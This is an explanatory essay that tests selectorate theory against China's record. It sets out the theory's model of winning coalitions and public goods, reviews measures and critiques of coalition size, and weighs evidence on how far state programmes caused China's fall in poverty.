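# China's public goods and selectorate theory: why a small ruling coalition built, insured and protected on a large scale

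## What selectorate theory claims and why China looks like an exception

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how rulers stay in office and how that shapes what their governments do. Its central claim is that a leader who needs only a few supporters can reward each of them richly and has little reason to spend on schools or clinics that everyone uses. Paying supporters individually becomes impossible when a leader needs millions of them, the theory says, so the leader has to win them with policies that help the whole country. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory around 2000 and set it out at book length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

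China seems not to fit selectorate theory. The Chinese Communist Party picks the country's leader behind closed doors, and ordinary voters cannot remove him. Yet under its rule, poverty has fallen on a mass scale, and the state has built infrastructure on a vast scale and, for a time, contained COVID-19. Whether any of this contradicts the theory depends on how power works in China and on what exactly the theory predicts.

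### The party-state

The party-state is the Chinese Communist Party and the government it controls. The party leads and the government administers, and at every level down to the small town the party secretary outranks the governor or mayor, as the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) explains. Some 101.3 million people belonged to the party at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026), the party's yearly statistical bulletin. That is about 7% of the population. Every five years a party congress elects a Central Committee, which has 205 full members and alternates who fill vacancies. About two dozen of the full members form the Politburo, and seven of those form its Standing Committee, the top decision-making body. Xi Jinping has led the party as general secretary since 2012 and also chairs the commission that oversees the armed forces. The officials below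 these bodies, whom the party appoints and manages, are called cadres. The party's Organization Department recruits and trains them and assigns them to posts throughout the party-state.

Formally, authority in the Chinese Communist Party runs upwards. Under the party constitution (English text, China Daily, 2023), the congress elects the Central Committee. The *Communique of the First Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (gov.cn, 2022) records that the new committee elected Xi general secretary at its first meeting. But the constitution also requires lower party bodies to defer to higher ones, and it lets the sitting Central Committee decide how many delegates the next congress will have and how the party will elect them. Leaders therefore have considerable influence over who will later choose the leader.

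### Two numbers and two kinds of goods

Selectorate theory describes every political system, from monarchy to mass democracy, by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. Residents outside the selectorate are called the unenfranchised.

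The selectorate can be much larger than the winning coalition. Saddam Hussein's Iraq gave every adult a vote, so its selectorate was large, but his survival depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. Other selectorates are small. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of England in 1199, when Richard I died and the whole selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. The same article includes nearly every Soviet citizen in the Soviet selectorate, because almost anyone had a chance, however small, of rising to prominence. By that standard, China's selectorate numbers hundreds of millions. If only party members count, it is still about 100 million.

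Leaders keep their coalitions together with two kinds of reward. A public good benefits everyone in the country, whether or not they support the leader. The 2001 article lists national security, property rights, individual liberties, the rule of law, public health and education. A private good, or rent, is a benefit the leader can limit to chosen supporters, such as a business privilege, a job for a relative, protection from prosecution or a licence to take bribes.

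In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, which sets out the formal model, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) note that most real policies mix public and private goods. Defence, for example, protects everybody but also enriches contractors, more so where the government hands contracts to cronies than where it takes bids. In their other example, many African governments forced farmers to sell at low official prices and then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to some of them. Higher prices would have helped every farmer, whereas the subsidies let governments choose whom to help.

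### The leader's budget

The model is an infinitely repeated game. In each round, the leader has a budget R, chooses a coalition of W members, buys x units of public goods at price p each, and gives each coalition member an amount g of private goods. This costs M = px + Wg in total, and the leader keeps the rest, R − M.

In that sum, W multiplies g but not x. Each additional supporter wants the same private payment as the others, so the cost of private goods rises with the size of the coalition. Public goods don't add to the cost in this way. For example, clean water that already reaches the whole country reaches a new supporter at no extra cost.

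The 2002 article illustrates this with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. If the leader spends it on a public good, the benefit is worth $20 to every person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, the same money gives each of them $100 in private goods, which they prefer. If the leader needs 100, each gets only $10 and would rather have the public good. The preference switches at 50 supporters, when either option is worth $20 to each of them.

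That example is all or nothing. A simplified one, made up for illustration, shows the mix shifting by degrees. Suppose a supporter values the two goods at √x + √g, so that each extra unit of either is worth a little less than the one before. The leader has M to spend and wants to please supporters as much as possible with it. The best plan is to spend until the last dollar does equal work on both sides. A dollar of public goods adds 1/(2p√x) to each supporter's satisfaction, and a dollar of private goods, split W ways, adds 1/(2W√g). Setting these equal gives √x/√g = W/p. Spending on public goods then stands to spending on private goods as W stands to p, and the public share of spending is

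W/(W + p).

With p = 100, the public share is 9% when W is 10, 50% when W is 100 and 99% when W is 10,000. The share is never zero, even for a tiny coalition, because its members also drink the water and use the roads.

### The challenger's offer and the loyalty norm

The leader is under pressure to spend the money because a challenger can propose his own coalition and package of rewards. The leader loses power only if fewer than W members of the existing coalition stay loyal and at least W members of the selectorate back the challenger. If the coalition has exactly W members, the challenger needs to win over only one of them, the one least attached to the leader, and can fill the other places from outside. His best offer is to spend the entire budget on rewards in his first round.

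If supporters considered only that round, the leader would have to match the challenger's offer and keep nothing. Uncertainty about the challenger's later coalition protects the leader. Members of the selectorate differ in their ties to any given politician, such as friendship or shared ideology, and the model assumes that nobody knows who is close to the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the W people closest to him, so a defector's chance of being included is W/S. With a coalition of ten and a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in 100,000. Those left out still enjoy the public goods, but they lose the private goods in every later round.

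The current leader has already chosen a coalition and can promise its members a steady flow of rewards. This makes them reluctant to desert, and their reluctance grows as W shrinks relative to S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this reluctance the loyalty norm. It lets the leader survive while spending less than the challenger offers.

How much less follows from a single condition. Write v(m) for the satisfaction of a coalition member when the leader spends m well, u(m) for that of an outsider who gets only the public part, and δ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to the next round compared with this one. Leaving aside small differences in personal attachment, the leader must spend the m at which

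v(m) = (1 − δ)v(R) + δ[(W/S)v(m) + (1 − W/S)u(m)].

The left side is the value of staying. The right side is the challenger's one-off windfall, followed by the chance of a place in his permanent coalition. In the square-root example, the condition has an exact solution. Let q be the fraction of normal rewards that a defector can expect to keep in later rounds, which equals W/S + (1 − W/S) × W/(W + p). The leader must then spend a fraction [(1 − δ)/(1 − δq)]² of the budget. The table uses p = 100, a selectorate of one million and δ = 0.5. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual country.

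| Winning coalition (W) | Public share of spending | Share of budget the leader must spend | Public goods as a share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

A small coalition thus holds down public goods both by tilting spending towards private rewards and by letting the leader spend less in total. The size of the selectorate also matters. If S is cut to 20 while W stays at 10, the leader has to spend 47% of the budget instead of 27%, because a defector now has an even chance of a place in the successor's coalition. Supporters' patience helps the leader, which surprised the researchers who developed the theory. Supporters who care a great deal about future rewards have more to lose by deserting, so they settle for less today. If δ is raised to 0.9 in the table's first row, the leader can stay in power by spending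 about 1% of the budget.

A large selectorate also gives a leader ready substitutes for anyone who proves disloyal, as the 2001 article argues about the Soviet Union. China's party has such a reserve. In September 2026 it expelled Zhang Youxia, a Politburo member and the vice chairman of its military commission, for what Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) called serious discipline and law violations. In October the Central Committee put another general on the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), a list of the personnel changes at that meeting, shows 33 members and alternates of the Central Committee expelled from the party and ten alternates promoted to full membership. These changes suggest that members knew they could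 be replaced, but they happened under a sitting leader, while the model's loyalty norm rests on fear of what a new leader would do.

### What the theory's authors found

Selectorate theory is meant to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity so often lose office while corrupt and warlike ones last. The 2001 article compared the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 with the 179 most autocratic. Income per person grew by an average of 3.04% a year under the democrats and 1.78% under the autocrats. Yet the article concluded, "For autocrats, bad policy is often good politics." Leaders with small coalitions who delivered both peace and very fast growth had a 10% chance of surviving 13.5 years in office. Those who presided over a thriving black market in foreign currency, a sign of favours to insiders, had a 10% chance of surviving 19 years.

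Bad policy helps small-coalition leaders stay in power only once they are entrenched. Half of those with good policies lasted at least five years, while half of those with bad policies lasted at least four. The 2003 book later linked larger coalitions with more spending on health and education, higher immunisation rates, better access to clean water and faster growth, although critics doubt that its admittedly crude measures separate coalition size from democracy in general.

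The 2001 article already mentions China, noting in a parenthesis that the country had had five leaders and two decades of strong growth in the five decades since its revolution. It does not explain the growth.

### The anomaly as an argument

Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that if the theory were right, every communist regime should resemble North Korea, with a narrow elite ruling by repression and doing little for general welfare. The data behind the 2003 book give China, Vietnam and North Korea identical values of W and S for nearly the whole period they cover, yet China and Vietnam grew rapidly while North Korea stayed poor. Gallagher and Hanson accept that China fits the theory's prediction that a tiny coalition drawn from a large selectorate produces a durable regime, but they dispute its prediction about public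 goods.

The objection to the theory has four premises:

1. China's winning coalition is small.
2. The party-state's policies caused the gains in welfare.
3. Those gains are public goods in the theory's sense.
4. For a coalition that small, the theory predicts much less than China has delivered.

China is a counterexample to selectorate theory if and only if all four are true. The theory may have other problems even if China is not a counterexample.

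The premise that China's ruling coalition is small would be false if a leader needed the support of many more people than the Politburo or the Central Committee to stay in power, for instance the cadres who run provinces and counties. There may also be no fact that settles how large the coalition is. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, an article on selectorate theory and autocracies, questions whether W (the size of the winning coalition) and S (the size of the selectorate) mean much where formal rules for replacing the leader are absent or count for little. In addition, the formula for the share of rewards provided as public goods, W/(W + p), makes a coalition small only relative to p, the price of public goods. If p is 100, the share is 7% for a coalition of the seven members of the Standing Committee and 67% for one of the 205 members of the Central Committee. If p is 100,000, both shares round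 to zero. Nobody has measured p for China, so a head count alone cannot show how few public goods the theory predicts.

The second premise is about cause, since poverty can fall under a government that did little to reduce it. The premise would fail if Chinese families, firms and foreign investors produced most of the improvement themselves, or if the state mainly undid damage it had done earlier. But these conditions are hard to apply because the theory counts property rights as a public good. A government that stops seizing harvests and lets farmers sell what they grow has therefore supplied a public good, even if it has spent no money. The premise would fail more clearly if evidence showed that the gains would have come under almost any policy the party might have chosen.

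The third premise depends on whether people can be excluded from the benefits. A railway that anyone may ride is close to a pure public good, but the contract to build it may be a rent. Schooling and insurance look less public if people can claim them only where they are registered under hukou, China's household registration system. If officials steered most of the benefits to people whose support they needed, the Chinese record would fit the theory, though on an unusually large scale.

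The theory also counts liberties as public goods, including coordination goods such as a free press and free assembly, which serve everyone but also help opponents organise. China restricts these, so it supplies fewer public goods overall than its railways suggest. But as Gallagher and Hanson point out, a ruler in the model chooses one overall level of public goods, so more clinics must come with more freedom. China has expanded its clinics and still tightly controls the press. The theory is flawed because its model doesn't allow this combination.

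Gallagher and Hanson's comparison with North Korea goes somewhat beyond what the model predicts. W and S determine the mix of spending and, in the square-root example, the fraction of the budget that the leader has to spend, but not the size of the budget. A government with ten times the money would buy ten times the public goods with the same coalition, so a rich autocracy can build a great deal while giving public goods a small share of its spending. This defence of the model is limited, because in the 2003 version people work less when taxes are too high, which leaves the ruler with less to spend. Even a tiny coalition will also want a public good that is very cheap for the benefit it brings. With p = 1 in the example, ten supporters would take 91% of their rewards as public goods.

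The fourth premise could also fail if the model is changed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the threat of revolution, which can lead a ruler either to placate the public with benefits or to suppress the goods that help people organise. Gallagher and Hanson would drop the assumption that all supporters want the same things, since a small coalition may demand growth if its members profit from it.

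The original model allows one more explanation for China, because the leader does not have to spend the whole budget to stay in power. With ten supporters in the table above, 73% of the budget is left over. In the theory this money is the leader's own, and according to the 2001 article, autocrats sometimes use it to encourage growth, though more often they use it for themselves. A Chinese leader who wanted to end rural poverty could pay for it with this money without upsetting anyone in the coalition. But if the theory explains China this way, it can predict only the minimum that a small-coalition ruler must spend on the public, not how much the ruler will spend.

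## How large China's winning coalition and selectorate are

The first premise is that China's winning coalition is small. Nobody has a list of the people whose support Xi Jinping needs, so researchers have either estimated the number from general features of the political system or inferred it from occasions when party bodies blocked or removed a leader.

### Scores from general features of a regime

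*Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes how the 2003 book measured W from four features of a country's government. A country gets a quarter of a point if its regime is not military and another if its chief executive neither inherited the job nor won it in a rigged or unopposed election. It gets a third quarter if recruitment to that job is open enough, and a fourth if parties compete. S depends only on the legislature. It is 1 if the legislature is elected, 0.5 if it is unelected and 0 if there is none.

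Under these rules China earns the first quarter point because its government is civilian. It misses the second and fourth because party insiders choose the leader without a contest and no other party may compete for power. China's W is therefore 0.5 if coders treat the top job as open to people outside a closed caste, and 0.25 if they don't. Its S is 1 if they count the national legislature, the National People's Congress, as elected. None of these facts changed when Deng Xiaoping began market reforms in 1978 and gave provincial officials more weight in Beijing, so China's scores stayed flat and matched North Korea's, as Gallagher and Hanson observed. The index therefore could not show any growth in the coalition that Deng's reforms may have caused.

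The index also misses large differences between places. Wong (2017), in *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes*, applied its rules to Hong Kong and Singapore and got a W of 0.75 for both, although by Wong's count Hong Kong's leader needed 600 supporters and Singapore's needed 1.2 million. In the book's data, W is larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 cases, which is impossible by definition. To fix this, Bormann and colleagues proposed measuring W as the population share of the ethnic groups represented in the executive. That would put China above 90%, since Han Chinese are more than nine-tenths of the population and run the government. This measure may be useful where ethnic groups compete for power, but it doesn't measure how many people a Chinese leader has to please.

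A newer measure uses V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on each country's institutions. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) combine four V-Dem items: the autonomy of the body that monitors elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether succession runs through a family, the army or a single party. They convert each item to standard deviations from the world average, average the four, and rescale the result so that the lowest value on record is 0 and the highest is 1. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) tests how well this measure and eight common indicators of regime type predict 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally predicted them better, even among non-democracies.

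China scores low on all four items because one party controls the succession and tolerates no independent opposition. But the items measure how open the coalition is to newcomers rather than how many people are in it, so all four scores could stay the same even if real power passed from the Politburo to the whole Central Committee.

Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, measured coalitions more directly by asking roughly 1,000 country experts which social groups kept each regime in power. The data cover some 2,000 regimes since 1789. Autocratic coalitions varied greatly in size, and formal institutions explained only part of the variation, so scores based on institutions contain considerable error. However, the survey counts any group whose withdrawal of support would substantially raise the risk of the regime falling, which can include whole classes of people with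 no say over who leads.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer, apparently because they face fewer successful uprisings. Selectorate theory, by contrast, holds that leaders last longest with small winning coalitions. Both can be true, because a regime can outlive many leaders. Xi may need very few supporters to keep his job, while the party may need tens of millions to keep ruling.

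### Who can remove a Chinese leader

The best-known attempt to identify the group that chooses China's leaders is Susan Shirk's *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). Shirk treats the Central Committee as that group and describes its relationship with the leaders as reciprocal accountability. Top leaders appoint the provincial chiefs, ministers and generals who sit on the committee, and the committee elects the top leaders. On this account, a general secretary has to look after officials he outranks, and the winning coalition is a majority of the committee, or just over 100 people today.

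Two episodes in Li and Gilli's *Accountability in One-party Government* (2011) give some support to this view. Hua Guofeng, who succeeded Mao Zedong in 1976, promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Colleagues who wanted a change of course forced him to hand over power in stages, and Deng replaced him. After 1989, Premier Li Peng tried to take budget revenue back from the provinces. Provincial officials on the Central Committee objected so strongly that the leadership postponed the committee's meeting and dropped the plan.

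Neither episode shows that the whole committee holds a veto. Hua lost the support of the Politburo, which suggests a coalition of one or two dozen. The provinces' victory over the budget was brief. Beijing removed Ye Xuanping, the Guangdong governor who had led the resistance, in 1991, and in late 1993 it scrapped the fiscal system he favoured. Dali Yang, in a critique that Gallagher and Hanson discuss, argues that Shirk's account also leaves out party elders and the army. A leader's survival could depend more on an elder with no committee seat than on a provincial governor who has one.

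Vietnam's Central Committee is stronger than China's. In 2001 it rejected the Politburo's recommendation to keep Le Kha Phieu as general secretary and chose Nong Duc Manh instead. Li and Gilli cite research by Edmund Malesky, Regina Abrami and Yu Zheng finding that Vietnam, with its broader ruling coalition, spends a larger share of its revenue on the public than China and does more to even out incomes between provinces. Selectorate theory would predict this, but the 2003 index doesn't reflect the difference between their coalitions because it gives both countries the same score. However, the comparison covers only two countries, which also differ in size and history.

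Power in China has become more concentrated since 1989. One person has normally held the top posts in the party, the state and the military. The Politburo Standing Committee grew to nine members in 2002 but is back to seven. Xi is in his third term as general secretary. The expulsion of 33 members and alternates of the Central Committee in 2026 makes it hard to see that body as a check on him.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that leaders who fear a coup will purge supporters and shrink the coalition, and that those who fear a revolt will enlarge it. The expulsions would fit a leader who fears disloyalty at the top, but also one too secure to worry about making enemies. They don't prove that W has fallen, because the party filled at least some of the empty seats. They are better evidence that Xi can replace individual supporters than that he needs fewer of them.

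Half of the party's 101.3 million members would make a far larger coalition. It is also the least plausible candidate, since ordinary members don't vote on the leader and the leadership controls how the party picks congress delegates. The candidates give these results in the formula W/(W + p), where p is the price of public goods:

| Candidate coalition | W | Public share if p = 100 | Public share if p = 100 million |
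|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo | 24 | 19% | about 0% |
| Majority of the Central Committee | 103 | 51% | about 0% |
| Full Central Committee | 205 | 67% | about 0% |
| Half of party members | 50.65 million | about 100% | 34% |

In this formula, p is also the number of supporters at which a leader would divide spending equally between public and private goods. It could be low for a good such as a vaccine formula, which costs the same however many people benefit. The cost of schools and clinics grows with the population, so in a country of 1.4 billion p could easily be many millions. The first premise is probably true in terms of numbers, since the groups known to have removed or restrained a Chinese leader number at most a couple of hundred people. But a coalition of that size implies few public goods only if p is well above 100, and for the most expensive services even a coalition of half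 the party would be too small to make public goods the larger share of spending.

### Why a large selectorate does not solve the puzzle

In the original theory, a large selectorate strengthens the loyalty norm and lets the leader spend less. If all 100 million party members count towards S, China should provide fewer public goods than a junta with an equally small coalition and only a few dozen people in its selectorate. The theory therefore contradicts the argument that China provides public goods because a leader chosen from and by so many people must take their interests seriously.

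Gilli and Li (2013), in *A Model of Chinese Central Government*, find instead that a selectorate of intermediate size disciplines a leader best. They use "selectorate" to mean the elite who can depose the leader and who enjoy special privileges, which is closer to a winning coalition. Their finding is therefore about how many people share power, not how many could in principle join them.

The reasoning, which their 2011 paper sets out in full, starts from an insider who knows that the leader is bad for the country. Let φ be the insiders' share of the population and X the total rents divided by the population, so that each insider receives X/φ. A new leader would choose a new group, in which today's insider has a chance φ of a place and can therefore expect rents of φ × X/φ, or just X. The new leader might also adopt a policy worth Δ to everyone, with probability π. The insider keeps the bad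 leader if the rents at risk are worth at least as much as the hoped-for policy:

X/φ − X ≥ πΔ, which is the same as φ ≤ X/(X + πΔ).

If the group is very small, its members have so much to lose that they tolerate anything the leader does. A larger group will remove a bad leader, and a leader who knows this may behave well to stay in office. But the leader's own share of future rents, also X/φ, shrinks as the group grows. Once that share is small enough, a selfish leader prefers to take what he can now and lose office.

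This model must be reinterpreted before it can apply to China. The Central Committee's 205 members are about one in 7 million of the population. Taken literally, the condition means that they would tolerate a bad leader unless the expected gain from a better one, πΔ, were almost 7 million times X. But real successors do not draw their coalition at random from the whole country. If sitting members had an even chance of keeping their places, each would expect to lose half of X/φ instead of nearly all of it, but πΔ would still have to exceed about 3.4 million times X before they turned on a bad leader. The threshold would be low only if they were almost certain to keep their places. Whether insiders restrain a leader therefore depends on the size of the coalition and on the party's rules and habits, which affect how safe members feel about a change at the top.

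Li and Gilli think the model explains China's first decade of reform, when Deng widened the circle of people with influence. It fits less well after 1989. They say the Central Committee then lost much of its power over the leadership. Under the model, this should have led to plunder, but the government kept promoting growth. They explain the later period by fear of popular revolt.

### Whether coalition size matters at all

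A small coalition makes China an anomaly only if coalition size affects what governments provide. The 2003 book's evidence for this came from comparisons across many countries, and it drew a serious statistical objection. The book's measure of W is closely correlated with democracy (about 0.8), so the book had to show that W mattered separately. Its regressions included democracy, but only the part that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes to W everything it shares with democracy, exactly as leaving democracy out would.

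For example, the book estimated that national savings rose by 12.6 points as W went from its lowest to its highest value. Clarke and Stone calculated that the method had wrongly added 23.0 points that were due to national income and subtracted 7.8 that were due to democracy, making the estimate 15.2 points too high. The corrected estimate is −2.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For government spending as a share of GDP, the estimate went from 2.3 to a statistically significant −4.5. Of the 70 estimates they checked, 28 lost significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction.

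Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism and ran new tests without the faulty method. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. These results are a strong reply to the statistical criticism, but they are less useful for explaining China. Much of the variation in W is still the difference between democracies and autocracies, and China's own score hardly moves, so it can't explain why the country changed.

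Wong's study of Hong Kong and Singapore avoids part of this problem. Before 1997, fewer than 20 people in London had a say in choosing Hong Kong's governor, and Wong puts the winning coalition at under ten. After the handover to China, an Election Committee chose the chief executive. By 2012 the committee had 1,200 members, and a candidate needed about 600 votes. The winning coalition (W) therefore grew at least sixtyfold, while its share of the selectorate (W/S) stayed at about half. Singapore, where Wong counts half the voters as the coalition, had no such change and serves as the comparison.

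Hong Kong's combined spending on education, welfare and health rose from 6.2% of GDP in 1992–96 to 8.4% in 1997–2001, while Singapore's fell from 4.8% to 4.3%. Hong Kong therefore gained 2.7 percentage points relative to Singapore. By 2007–11 this gain had shrunk to 1.1 points because Singapore's spending had recovered. Corruption, Wong's main measure of private goods, did not clearly change in Hong Kong relative to Singapore. Wong suggests that corruption may depend on the ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate (W/S) rather than on the size of the coalition (W).

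The result matters for China because the change in Hong Kong, from under ten supporters to 600, covers the whole range between the Politburo and the Central Committee. If differences on that scale affect public spending, it matters a good deal which body a Chinese leader answers to. But two cases are too few for a statistical test, and the Asian financial crisis began in the same year as the handover. The spending levels are also hard to reconcile with the theory, since even before 1997 Hong Kong spent more of its GDP on these services than Singapore, whose coalition was supposedly over 100,000 times larger. Wong acknowledges that one could instead define Singapore's coalition as the ruling party's central executive committee. That would make Hong Kong's higher spending less surprising, but it would also show how much the result depends on how the analyst defines the coalition.

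China's villages provide a larger test. From the 1980s the party-state let villagers elect their village leaders, starting at different times in different places, so researchers can compare villages that already had elections with those that did not yet have them. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2014) did this in *Elections in China*, using administrative records from more than 200 villages. Elections significantly increased spending on public goods that villagers paid for. They also moderately reduced income inequality and probably reduced corruption. This is good evidence that officials who need more people's support serve more people, although an appointed party secretary still governed alongside the elected leaders.

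The party-state later took much of this power back. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, argue that autocrats allow local elections when their bureaucracy is too weak to supervise village officials, since villagers can see what those officials do. Once the bureaucracy is strong enough, it no longer needs villagers to help supervise them. In the published version, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2022) find that villages lost autonomy as regional governments gained resources, and that remote villages lost less of it. Beijing had widened the coalition in the villages for its own purposes, without making its hold on power depend on more people.

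## How much of the fall in poverty the state brought about

Poverty reduction is the strongest case for the second premise, that the party-state's policies caused the gains in welfare. But a state can reduce poverty in several ways. It can stop doing things that keep people poor, as China did when it gave up collective farming. It can create general conditions for growth, for example by opening the country to trade and building roads. Or it can run programmes for poor places and households. Selectorate theory can easily explain why a ruler would drop a harmful policy, since he may lose nothing by it, but heavy spending on the poor is harder for the theory to explain.

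### The record and the choice of line

China's current official poverty line, the 2010 standard, is about $2.30 a day in 2011 prices, adjusted for the local cost of living. According to Lugo, Niu and Yemtsov (2021), in the World Bank study *Rural Poverty Reduction and Economic Transformation in China*, 770 million rural people (97.5% of the rural population) were poor by that line in 1978, and 6 million (0.6%) were in 2019. By the World Bank's line of $1.90 a day, China accounted for almost three-quarters of the worldwide fall in extreme poverty between 1981 and 2017. At $5.50 a day, a line typical of countries with China's income, almost a quarter of the population was still poor at the end of the 2010s.

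These figures apply one fixed line to all four decades, but the government has used three. Chen and Ravallion (2020), in *Reconciling the Conflicting Narratives on Poverty in China*, put the first, from 1985, at $0.98 a day in the same prices. It covered 2,100 calories, mostly from coarse grain and starchy vegetables, and left about 15% for everything besides food. The government raised the line in 2000 and 2011 as people came to expect more. Measured by the line in force at the time, poverty fell much less than it did by the fixed line.

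| Poverty line | National poverty rate | Fall in the number of poor people |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank line, fixed at $1.90 a day | Almost 90% in 1981, under 4% in 2016 | Over 800 million |
| Chen and Ravallion's line, which rises with average income | 88% in 1981, 23% in 2014 | Over 500 million |
| Official line in force at each date | 19% in 1985, 8% in 2011 | About 140 million since 1985 |

The choice of poverty line also affects which policies get the credit. A low line gives most of it to the farm reforms of the early 1980s, while a high one gives more to later growth and programmes. Ravallion (2021) calculated in *Poverty in China since 1950* that, by a line of $0.90 a day, almost two-thirds of the poverty of 1981 had gone by 1987. By the higher 2010 standard, only a quarter of the fall in rural poverty between 1978 and 2019 came before 1990, and a third came between 2000 and 2010.

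### Where the extra income came from

Lugo and colleagues used household surveys from 1988 to 2018 to work out which kinds of income lifted rural people over the 2010 standard. They start from an identity:

income per person = (adults ÷ household members) × (income from farming, industry, services, transfers and property ÷ adults).

They then take two surveys and change one component at a time from its value in the earlier survey to its value in the later one, recalculating the poverty rate after each change. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they average over all possible orders.

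Rural poverty fell from 61% to 40% between 1988 and 1995, mainly because earnings per farm worker grew by about 8% a year. Between 1995 and 2002 farming contributed almost nothing, and work in industry and services became the main contributor. After 2007 transfers contributed most, which include both money sent home by migrants and payments from the state. In 2013, private transfers lowered the rural poverty rate by 12 percentage points and public transfers by about 4. Public transfers had their largest effect between 2013 and 2018, when their share of the poorest fifth's income doubled from 10% to 20%. Families also had fewer children to support throughout, which accounted for about a third of the fall in poverty between 1988 and 1995 and about half between 2013 and 2018.

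Lugo and colleagues call this an accounting exercise and don't claim that it shows causes. A farmer's higher earnings count as labour income whether they come from harder work, a state irrigation canal or a better official price for grain. Money from a migrant son counts as a private transfer, although he could leave only because the government had relaxed hukou. Research they cite finds that when the state began paying rural pensions, some adult children left to find work elsewhere and some older people worked less, so the pension changed other incomes too. Part of the shift to transfers is an artefact, because from 2013 the official survey stopped counting long-term migrants as members of their rural households. Their wages dropped out of those households' labour income, and only the money they sent home was still counted, as a transfer.

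According to the same study, several countries, including Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil, cut poverty by more than China did for each point of economic growth. China stands out because its income per head grew by 8.4% a year for four decades. Rising inequality slowed the fall in poverty until about 2010. This pattern fits a government that pursued growth and, for most of the period, let the poor share in it, rather than one that put the poor first.

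### What the anti-poverty programmes achieved

*Reflections on Poverty Reduction in China* (Bikales, 2021) points out that real rural incomes rose by over 160% and poverty halved between 1978 and 1985, before China had any agency or programme for reducing poverty. The government set up an agency in 1986 and ran four rounds of programmes up to 2020. To find out what the programmes achieved, researchers have to estimate how the places that received money would have done without it.

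Researchers could estimate the effect of the 1994–2000 plan well because a county's eligibility depended largely on whether its income was below a cut-off. Counties just below the cut-off should otherwise resemble those just above it, so a gap that opens between them is probably due to the plan. *Evaluating China's poverty alleviation program* (Meng 2013) used this method, called regression discontinuity, and found that the plan raised rural incomes in the treated counties by about 38%. This is strong evidence that the spending raised incomes, though mainly for counties near the cut-off. *The Effects of a Multifaceted Poverty Alleviation Program on Rural Income* (Li, Song and colleagues 2025) estimated a smaller gain of 10.9% for counties that Beijing had designated as key poor counties. The gain came mainly from support for local industry, farming and public services, and the effects were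 especially large for the poorest households.

The round of poverty alleviation that began in 2012 concentrated on 14 poor regions containing 680 counties and 240 million people. Huang and You (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of China's Fourth Round of Poverty Alleviation Program*, compared growth inside and outside these regions before and after 2012. Before 2012, counties inside were poorer but grew at a similar pace. By 2019 the programme had raised their GDP per head by over 45%. A second comparison, limited to counties on either side of the regions' borders, gave almost the same estimate. Household surveys showed rural incomes about 26% higher by 2015. The programme moved many people from below $1.90 a day to between $1.90 and $5.50, but it hardly changed the share above $5.50.

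The gain in GDP is surprisingly large for the money. The government spent 813.6 billion yuan between 2012 and 2019, or about 3,400 yuan per resident. Huang and You controlled for other policies, but some of the measured effect may still come from roads, loans or investment that the same places received through other channels. They also cite a study of provinces which found that 10% more anti-poverty money cut the poverty rate by less than 1%.

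The earlier rounds did not always reach the poor. By Huang and You's account, politics distorted the first list of poor counties. When Beijing revised the list in 1993, counties already on it pressed to stay, so Beijing set their income limit at 700 yuan a head, compared with 400 for newcomers. The 2001–2011 round paid for projects in poor villages but raised the incomes of only the better-off villagers. Some of this fits selectorate theory, since places with political influence gained at the expense of places without it. But the theory would not predict a 38% gain in income for the farmers of poor counties, who had no such influence.

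### The targeted programme of 2013–2020

Xi Jinping first called for "precise" poverty alleviation in 2013. The government then sent several hundred thousand officials to the countryside to register poor households one by one. The registry initially covered 128,000 villages and close to 90 million people, and recorded each family's members, income and needs. Officials assigned to each village and county drew up a plan from five kinds of help: local farm businesses, education, relocation, payments for protecting the environment, and social assistance. They then checked the results. Xi set 2020 as the deadline for having no poor counties, villages or registered people left, and the government planned to move 10 million people out of poor areas. The central and provincial governments spent 186.2 billion yuan on poverty alleviation in 2019, whereas before 2012 they had never spent more than 50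 billion in a year.

In November 2020 the government announced that it had met its targets. Bikales sees no reason to doubt that the registered households had risen above the poverty line, but notes that the government has not published the data outsiders would need to check this. He rejects the broader claim that China had ended extreme poverty, because the registry left out the urban poor and households fall into poverty all the time. When COVID-19 put people out of work in 2020, officials concentrated on the last 5.51 million poor people on the registry and on keeping others on it from falling back into poverty, rather than on newly poor families who had never been registered.

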